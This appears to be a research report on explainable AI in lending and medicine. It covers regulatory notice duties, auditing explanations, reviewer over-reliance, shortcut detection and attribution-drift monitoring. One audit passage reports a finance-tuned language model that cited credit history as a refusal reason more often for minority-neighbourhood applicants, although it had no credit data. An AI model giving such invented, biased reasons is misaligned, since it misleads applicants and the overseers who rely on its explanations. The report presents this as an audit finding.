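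Lenders also have some choice under the rules. The commentary gives two example methods, both of which pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who just passed. Suppose she gets 10 points for income and 20 for payment history. If all applicants average 25 for income and 30 for payment history, she falls further short on income. But she falls further short on payment history when compared with those who just passed, if they average 22 and 38. A notice could list both factors, but when there are dozens, the choice of comparison group can determine which ones are listed.

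Shapley values do not settle this choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that even if they add up exactly to the applicant's shortfall, the comparison group may not be appropriate. They may also fail to identify the reason to put in the notice. For example, a large contribution from a group of features about revolving credit, such as credit cards, could reflect a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

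The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that these duties apply to lenders using complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with other guidance documents. The withdrawal did not change the underlying regulation, Regulation B, so lenders still have to give the principal reasons.

A newer rule limits what applicants can do with those reasons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the regulation has not included the "effects test" since 21 July 2026. That test let applicants object to a neutral-looking factor because it put a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant may now learn from the notice exactly which factor counted against her but be unable to challenge it on that ground under the regulation. The National Fair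 Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court.

### Checking an explanation from outside

One reply to Bordt and colleagues is that an applicant does not have to trust the bank if an independent auditor can run its model. Some easy checks are to test a counterfactual with a single query, compare LIME's linear approximation with the model's outputs for similar applicants, and recalculate SHAP values from a stated baseline. These would expose an explanation unrelated to the model.

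These checks would not expose a selective explanation. All of the 100 or more counterfactuals for a person in the German credit data would pass, as would all three rows of SHAP values for the invented applicant. With access to the code and training data, the auditor could rule out faulty software or absurd settings, but she would struggle to show that a reasonable-looking choice was wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on data she chooses.

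They go too far when they call explanations useless to such an auditor. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the paper's worst-case results were pessimistic. But it left approximate or incorrect explanations to future research, and an auditor has to worry about those when the bank is her opponent.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) considers an auditor, or a group of users, who collects decisions with their explanations and looks for inconsistencies. The number of decisions needed can be very large, especially when the model has many features or each explanation covers only a small region. Suppose an explanation applies only to people who match the applicant on ten independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. On average, one person in 1,024 will match, so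 an auditor who relied on other applicants' explanations would need about a thousand of them to find one useful comparison. With 20 features, she would need about a million. She could instead invent near-copies of the applicant and run the model on them, but she would have to repeat this for every explanation she wanted to check.

Large audits can reveal patterns that no applicant could see in their own letter. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the neighbourhood. In 7 of 15 comparisons, one model, adapted for finance, gave credit history as a reason more often for the version from a minority neighbourhood. For Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, the rate was 52.6%, compared with 45.9% for the other version. The model had received no credit information about anyone, so credit history could not have been a factor actually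 scored.

An auditor also has to know that they are testing the system that made the decision. In CK's case, the score she received did not match the assessment behind her refusal. If an auditor had queried only the system that produced the favourable score, its explanation could have passed every check without showing why the phone company turned CK down. To prevent this, a company would have to record the model version and input data used for each decision.

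## Whether people decide better when they see explanations

Audits usually come after the decisions they examine, so organisations rely on a reviewer to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. A loan officer, for example, can approve an application the model would refuse. Insurance supervisors accept that such review partly makes up for a model being hard to explain. The review works only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong, which explanations are supposed to help her do.

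### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A reviewer who sees a model's advice can make two kinds of mistake:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| She rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a definition under which people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the habit of letting a machine's output replace the search for evidence. Trust is separate from reliance, since a doctor may distrust a system and still follow it because she has no time to do otherwise.

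Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of a model's decisions, of which 80 are right. She accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so she ends up with 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions. Explanations then make the model more convincing, and she accepts 10 percentage points more of both kinds. She now gets 80 + 6 = 86 right, although she catches only six of the model's 20 mistakes instead of eight. If the model is right with probability $p$, and acceptance rises by $d$ whatever the advice, her accuracy on yes-or-no decisions changes by

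$$p\,d - (1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d$$

When a decision has two options and explanations make people accept the model's answers more often, regardless of whether those answers are right, accuracy rises as long as the model is right more than half the time. An experiment can therefore show that explanations raise accuracy even if they make people worse at catching errors, which is the purpose of a safeguard.

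### Heat maps in a factory and a hospital

Some of the strongest evidence for explanations comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a quality score from the same model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the model had found a suspected defect. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on good and defective boards, was 88.6% without heat maps and 96.3% with them. Workers with heat maps also overruled 96.9% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others, and took no longer.

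The same researchers gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest X-rays to check for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, and defenders of explanations cite this gain of 4.7 points. Radiologists with heat maps overruled 50.8% of the model's wrong predictions, and those without overruled 57.7%, so Hatherley and colleagues' claim that heat maps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions is true only of the factory workers. Judging by the published accuracy figures, the model was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the difference between the radiologists may be due to chance. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions. The whole gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms, which spares healthy patients unnecessary scans but does not make the radiologists a better check on the model.

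A larger experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour and published in 2023, tested directly whether clinicians would notice a faulty model (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. They were right about 73% of the time unaided. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

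The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have made no difference. The heat maps revealed the fault by highlighting signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but many clinicians still followed the advice. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

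### What the experiments compare

Many results that favour explanations come from comparing people who receive a model's advice and an explanation with people who receive no advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The prediction and heat map together raised accuracy by six percentage points, but the heat map added only 0.8 of those points, which was not statistically significant.

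The title of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is also easy to misread as saying that the explanations improved accuracy. The study's 121 participants detected about 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with advice from a model. The results were almost the same whether the advice came with an explanation or with figures on the model's performance.

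Another problem is that early experiments often used models much more accurate than the participants, who could improve by agreeing with the model more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME-style highlights reached 88%. Explanations gave no significant improvement over the confidence score on any task. On beer reviews and law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong.

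The largest recent synthesis is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), who used AI agents in *AutoAnalysis* to find and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself. This is the broadest evidence in favour of explanations, but those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory.

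An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers covered 74 studies and found that explanations did not help people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined those studies and found that only ten gave participants the right answer after each case. Where people had explanations but not this feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two, by 0.31 standard deviations. Where they had both, it did better by 0.30, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn when to believe the AI.

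This is plausible, but none of the 74 studies varied the feedback to test it. Bansal's participants got feedback after every case, and they outperformed both the model and unaided people. But those who saw only a confidence score did too, so the explanations cannot account for the improvement.

### Experiments with written explanations

Language models can explain an answer in prose, which is easier to read than a bar chart. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Some saw only a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others also saw its written reasons, in neutral or persuasive wording. Accuracy was about the same in every group, even though all of them got feedback. People followed the advice significantly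 more often when it came with neutrally worded reasons, and in an exploratory analysis this was true of both right and wrong advice.

A study of radiologists had a more hopeful result. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. However, the instructions that produced the reasoning also made GPT-4's own diagnoses more accurate, with 80% correct instead of 75%. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this removed the cases where help made the most difference, so it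 is still unclear whether the reasoning itself helps.

The third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, resembles how doctors are taught to think. Yet radiologists who saw it adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasons were correct. Those who saw a single diagnosis adopted a wrong one 25% to 31% of the time. The model erred on partly different cases in each format, which may explain some of the gap.

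### Whether the reviewer can check the answer

A heat map that marks a missing component leaves the worker little to decide, because they can compare that spot with a picture of a good board. A heat map over bone shows a doctor which part of the image the model used, but she still has to realise why using bone is wrong and then make the diagnosis herself.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no difference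 to over-reliance. On the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance, because following a line is much less work than solving such a maze. In later experiments, over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow or a correct answer paid more.

In the mazes, a line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. Explanations in credit and medicine mostly can't provide such proof. A loan officer who sees "missed payment: +0.15" can at best check that the applicant really missed the payment, which doesn't confirm that the applicant will default.

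Explanations can still help by pointing to evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people and AI answered questions together. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging sentiment, and estimated that explanations could raise accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone, mostly by helping people use information they already had in front of them. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation did improve people's decisions.

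Expertise matters less than one might expect when the check is easy. Laypeople who did the Siemens task online gained 6.3 points from heat maps, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. When the check is hard, medical training alone may not be enough, as the results with the biased models showed. There is little evidence about professionals, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. Those studies tried explanations and other ways of improving reliance. Seven found positive effects, five found negative effects and six found no clear effect.

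Whether explanations help also depends on the kind of error the model makes. Most people could judge the book reviews that Bansal's model got wrong, and on those reviews explanations improved accuracy by 5% over a confidence score. A doctor could similarly judge an explanation that lists asthma as lowering a patient's risk from pneumonia. She would have less reason to object to a bias that matches a common expectation, such as that very old patients often get pneumonia.

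### Feeling informed

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further, although they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their confidence did not change after the answer but rose slightly after the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, explanations had no effect on confidence, and people were more confident when the AI expressed more certainty.

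Self-reported trust is also weak evidence of better decisions. In a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, people reported about as much trust with empty "placebic" explanations as with real ones. This does not show that they would follow wrong advice equally often with both kinds.

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, compared what people felt they knew with what they actually knew. He asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter got no explanation, a quarter saw the points system of a transparent model, and the rest saw either Shapley values or counterfactuals for a neural network. He chose a case in which the transparent model and the neural network behaved alike.

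| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the request and get the loan (1 to 7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew how to change it (0 to 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knew which facts counted for or against them (0 to 2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Could predict the effect of other changes (0 to 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

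People who saw Shapley values felt more able to get the loan but were hardly better than the uninformed group at saying how to get it. They did best at saying which facts had counted for or against them, which is what Shapley values show. People who saw counterfactuals learned about the two changes mentioned in them, but the counterfactuals seem to have made them worse at predicting the effects of other changes.

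The test favours the points system, since a reader can add up the points for a different application. Common sense was also a poor guide, because the correct way to improve the chances of getting the loan was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500. Even so, a bank that only asked customers whether they felt able to change their request and get the loan would have rated counterfactuals about as highly as the points system. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021) adds that choosing explanations by users' reactions will favour those that reveal fewer ethical problems, because explanations that expose discrimination get more complaints.

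Some people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so participants had little reason to read the explanation. A reviewer also has little reason to read it when she and the model make the same mistake.

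### Human review as a control

A bank that names human review as a safeguard should measure how many of the model's mistakes its reviewers catch. It can mix cases with known wrong advice into the ordinary work, as Jabbour's team did. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points.

How often reviewers agree with the model is a poor measure of how well they decide. In a parole experiment reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% with them. The difference was not significant, and even a large difference would not have shown whether participants were rejecting the advice they should have rejected.

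Planted errors would also give reviewers prompt feedback, which ordinary work often provides late or, for refused loans, not at all.

Another option is to make reviewers commit to a decision before they see the model's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested three ways of making people think first, including this one. All three reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though participants liked them less. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these methods also made people reject more correct advice. They therefore suit decisions where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

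A confidence score may work as well as an explanation if it is accurate, meaning the model is right in about 70% of the cases it rates at 70%. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before using them. A score also doesn't protect against a systematic fault, because a model that associates old age with pneumonia can be confident and wrong. Reviewers may not respond to the score either, since confidence only weakly predicted when people switched answers in *AI, Take the Wheel*. A bank could avoid that problem with a fixed rule that sends every low-confidence case to a full review.

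An independent second opinion is better for faults that the model does not flag. The reviewer judges the case without seeing the model's answer, and someone else looks at any disagreement. If the model and the reviewer each miss 20% of bad loans and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of bad loans will get past both. A reviewer who accepts the model's advice still misses 20%. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well known to outperform either alone.

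In practice the gain will be smaller, because people and models find some of the same cases hard. A full second judgement also takes more work than approving a recommendation. The Swedish mammography trial limited that work by using the model's risk score to decide which images needed two radiologists. Explanations are most useful to the person who settles the disagreements, if they point to something that person can check, such as a debt on file that the applicant has already repaid.

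## Whether explanations detect faults that other tests miss

A reviewer sees one case at a time, but a fault in a model can affect thousands. Some faults pass ordinary accuracy tests because the model has learned a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the available data but has no real connection to it. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces, and could not answer when he couldn't see them. If explanations reliably expose shortcuts, they belong among a bank's or hospital's controls, even if they leave the rest of the model obscure.

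### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps showed that the deep network responded mainly to the horse and rider, while the older classifier responded mainly to the lower left corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text there naming their source. Nobody had noticed this text, and an ordinary test could not reveal that the classifier relied on it, because the test pictures had it too.

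When the researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's output hardly changed. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

The deep network also used a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye. They found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps were bright at the borders. The network took only square pictures as input, so software had padded the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

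In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several recently published systems. They used 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 X-rays of patients with it, mostly from scientific publications and websites. The networks could therefore use any difference between the two sources as a sign of the disease. On X-rays from Spain, they lost half of their predictive performance.

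Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also image edges, arrows and the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the two sources. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

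In this case, the test on outside data had already revealed a fault, and the maps helped identify it. But DeGrave and colleagues also found shortcuts that an outside test could miss. The networks used the patient's position in the image, and position differed between positive and negative cases in the Spanish data too. Some of the networks' remaining performance on the Spanish data may therefore have come from shortcuts. This is the best evidence that explanations can add something to external testing.

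This is weaker evidence that explanations are necessary, although the researchers call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, because they already knew from how the data had been assembled that shortcuts were likely. Other researchers look for shortcuts directly in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate positive cases from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same property as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 dataset and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections before training and selects images for a person to review. Both approaches can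 catch problems before anyone builds a diagnostic model, but someone has to decide in advance which properties to check.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap can only reveal a model's faults if it depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a new network on the same data with the labels shuffled. It memorised the shuffled labels but was no more accurate than chance on new images. A useful map should change a great deal in both tests, since both remove the relationship the original network learned between images and their labels.

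Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model. A radiologist who saw a neat outline of the lungs could easily conclude that the network was using them.

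After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers of the model, a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original. They concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them.

Later work questions how much failing these checks proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed when the test images contained more than one object and only one object determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, do respond to randomised weights. A bank or hospital should still run these checks, because they take little effort and can expose a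 useless tool. But passing them shows only that the explanation responds to large changes in the model, so it could still miss a shortcut that changes the model only slightly.

### Faults that nobody suspects

The researchers who studied the COVID-19 networks had good reason to suspect the markers, but a validator usually doesn't know which fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case by deliberately building faulty models. One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty, and trained a network on the result. To confirm the fault, they added the tag to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than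 85% of these images switched to the pre-puberty class. In sound networks, fewer than 10% switched. They also made networks that relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps of networks that relied on the tag highlighted it. But a validator who doesn't know about the tag may be looking at images without it, and on those the heatmaps showed no clear sign of the fault. Reliance on the blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. The heatmaps also raised false alarms, because they partly highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it.

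The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
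| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea the user supplies, such as "hospital tag". Only people who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when the fault is unknown. That is right if the explanation has to settle whether to use the model, but if it only has to prompt a further test, raising doubt may be enough. People without a warning rated the faulty model a point lower when they saw heatmaps or concept scores than when they saw only predictions.

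Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also think the conclusion is too pessimistic. They show that the similarity scores behind it are hard to interpret, since heatmaps of pure noise scored almost as well as ideal ones. They instead train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. For each kind of fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on the other 30 of each.

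The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time from heatmaps and 80% to 89% of the time from lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained information about the fault, although people often could not see it. But the classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same fault it was looking for. A bank that could build such a training set would already know about the fault and could test for it directly.

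Evidence from computer security is also mixed. In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed the use of explanations in that field and worked through a case in which a developer uses them to remove shortcuts from a system that detects network attacks. Some explanations helped, while others suggested the wrong conclusion. Only 14% of the studies they reviewed tested explanations on users.

### Explanation tools on credit models

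Credit models use tables of named features, so a validator may find it easier to recognise a suspicious feature. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, and two Stanford professors tested tools from seven companies, as well as open-source tools, on models trained with American credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

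Each tool listed the ten features that mattered most to a model overall. The researchers then changed all ten in the direction that should lower the predicted risk of default, and measured how far the predictions fell. They compared this drop with the effect of changing ten random features, and of changing the ten features most closely correlated with the listed ones. Across a logistic regression, a large neural network and XGBoost, 14 of the 16 lists based on SHAP lowered the predictions more than both comparison sets did. On the logistic regression, lists from tools based on LIME or counterfactuals lowered them less than random features did.

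The tools often disagreed about complex models. Two tools typically shared about seven of their ten chosen features for models with 44 features, but about two for models with over 600. Much of this disagreement came from near-duplicate features, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. When the researchers grouped features by the type of credit information, pairs of SHAP tools agreed on eight out of ten.

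This result is encouraging for SHAP, and the test is more practical than most laboratory tests. It shows that the listed features affect the models' predictions, but not that the tools can find faults, because the researchers planted none and had no complete account of the models to check against. Changing ten features also affected the neural network much less than the logistic regression, probably because the network spreads its information over hundreds of features. A fault spread in the same way might never appear in a top-ten list.

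Finding the features behind a problem does not always help to fix it, either. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that lenders' usual remedy for racial disparities, dropping or adjusting the few features that contribute most to them, made models less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model did much better without explaining anything first. Blattner and colleagues describe one set of tests in which the models found this way raised approval rates for minority applicants by 10 to 22 percentage points, but also approved more people who would default.

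### Four explanation metrics

An *explanation metric* is a number that is computed from explanations and can trigger a control, such as a new review or a limit on use. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, sort existing metrics into six categories and criticize the lack of an agreed standard for any of them. The four below would suit a lender. In the formulas, $f$ is the model, $x$ is an applicant, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are slightly altered versions of $x$, and $\phi_j(x)$ is the attribution for feature $j$.

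**Local fidelity** measures how closely a simple approximation $g_x$, such as LIME's line, matches the model near the applicant. The average error is

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl|f(z_k) - g_x(z_k)\bigr|$$

In the invented credit model, LIME's line puts the refused applicant's risk at 0.5 instead of 0.6. It is also wrong by 0.1 for the other three kinds of applicant, so $E$ is 0.1. A lender could withhold any explanation with an error above a set limit.

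**Stability** compares the explanations of similar applicants. One version takes the largest change in the attributions relative to the change in the input:

$$S(x) = \max_{k}\ \frac{\sum_j \bigl|\phi_j(z_k) - \phi_j(x)\bigr|}{\lVert z_k - x\rVert}$$

A high instability value is a reason to look closer, but the abrupt change may come from the model rather than the explanation. A tool that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable, so a low value doesn't prove that the explanations are good.

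**Reliance on a restricted feature** is that feature's share of the average absolute attribution. For feature $r$ and $n$ applicants,

$$R_r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_r(x_i)|}{\sum_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_j(x_i)|}$$

A lender might require this metric to stay below 10% for postcode, which can stand in for race. The metric misses indirect routes, because a model could get much the same information from the distance to the nearest branch.

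**Attribution drift** compares the shares in two periods:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \bigl|R_j^{\text{new}} - R_j^{\text{old}}\bigr|$$

Every percentage point that one feature gains is a point that others lose, so the formula halves the sum to avoid counting it twice.

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, list properties that any risk metric should have. It should be *reliable*, meaning that it gives the same value when the system has not changed, and *valid*, meaning that it measures what the user cares about. SHAP values estimated from random samples can be unreliable. A lender can check this by computing $D$ between two random halves of the same month's applicants. If chance alone produces 6 points of drift, an alarm set at 10 will sometimes go off when nothing has changed.

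Seth and Sankarapu also warn that a developer can adjust a metric's settings until the score looks good. To prevent this, the lender should set the baseline and feature groups before seeing any results, and someone other than the developer should approve any changes.

### An alarm about postcodes

Suppose a lender retrains its credit model every quarter and investigates if attribution drift exceeds 10 percentage points, an illustrative limit. After one retraining, the shares of average absolute SHAP look like this:

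| Feature | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Debt | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Income | 20% | 15% | −5 |
| Postcode | 10% | 30% | +20 |

The absolute changes add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, which is above the limit, so the validator starts an investigation.

1. He finds out whether the model or the applicants changed by running the old model on the new applicants. If postcode's share stays near 10%, the cause is the retraining. If it rises to 30%, the lender may simply be attracting people from different places.
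2. He checks the data. The postcode field may have a new format, or the latest training data may come from an unusual period.
3. He varies postcode directly. He takes 1,000 recent applicants, gives each one several other postcodes, leaves everything else alone and counts how many decisions change. Suppose 30 changed under the old model and 150 change under the new one. This confirms that postcode now decides many more cases.
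4. If so, the lender restricts the new model. It could go back to the old one, or send the affected applications to a loan officer until the developers have explained or removed the effect.

The evidence comes from the third step, because direct queries can answer a specific question better than attributions can. The alarm helped by giving a reason to ask about postcode.

The benefit is speed. If loans take a year to show their full default rate and the lender makes 1,000 a month, it will have made about 12,000 loans before the first month's results are complete. An alarm on the day of the retraining could stop the lender from making most of them on a faulty basis. Missed payments in the first few months would also give some warning, but a small increase is hard to tell from chance, and the lender could never learn from them that the model was refusing good applicants because of where they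 live.

The alarm doesn't show whether the new model is worse. Postcode might have become a better predictor, for instance because a large local employer has closed, though using it might still be unlawful. The shares also don't show the size of the attributions. Suppose the average attributions were 4, 3, 2 and 1 percentage points of risk before, and are 1, 0.83, 0.5 and 1 now. These give the shares in the table, but the attribution for postcode is unchanged and the other three have shrunk, which calls for a different investigation.

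The shares also don't show direction. If the retrained model began to treat high income as a sign of risk, income's share could stay at 20%. Monitoring for drift detects only changes, so it would miss a fault that was there from the start, such as the pneumonia model's treatment of asthma as a good sign.

### Attribution drift and ordinary monitoring

Lenders already monitor their inputs, their predictions and, eventually, their errors. A common measure for inputs is the population stability index. It divides a feature such as income into bands, and compares the share of applicants in each band before ($e_b$) and after ($a_b$):

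$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (a_b - e_b)\,\ln\frac{a_b}{e_b}$$

Attributions can add only a limited amount to this. If the model, the baseline and the SHAP settings stay the same, an applicant's attributions depend only on her inputs, so a group's attributions cannot change unless its inputs do. Researchers studying *explanation shift*, a change in the pattern of explanations between the training data and new data, hope to use the fact that attributions give more weight to the inputs that affect the model's output. With 600 features, some will always be shifting, and a lender would like to ignore the ones that don't affect the output.

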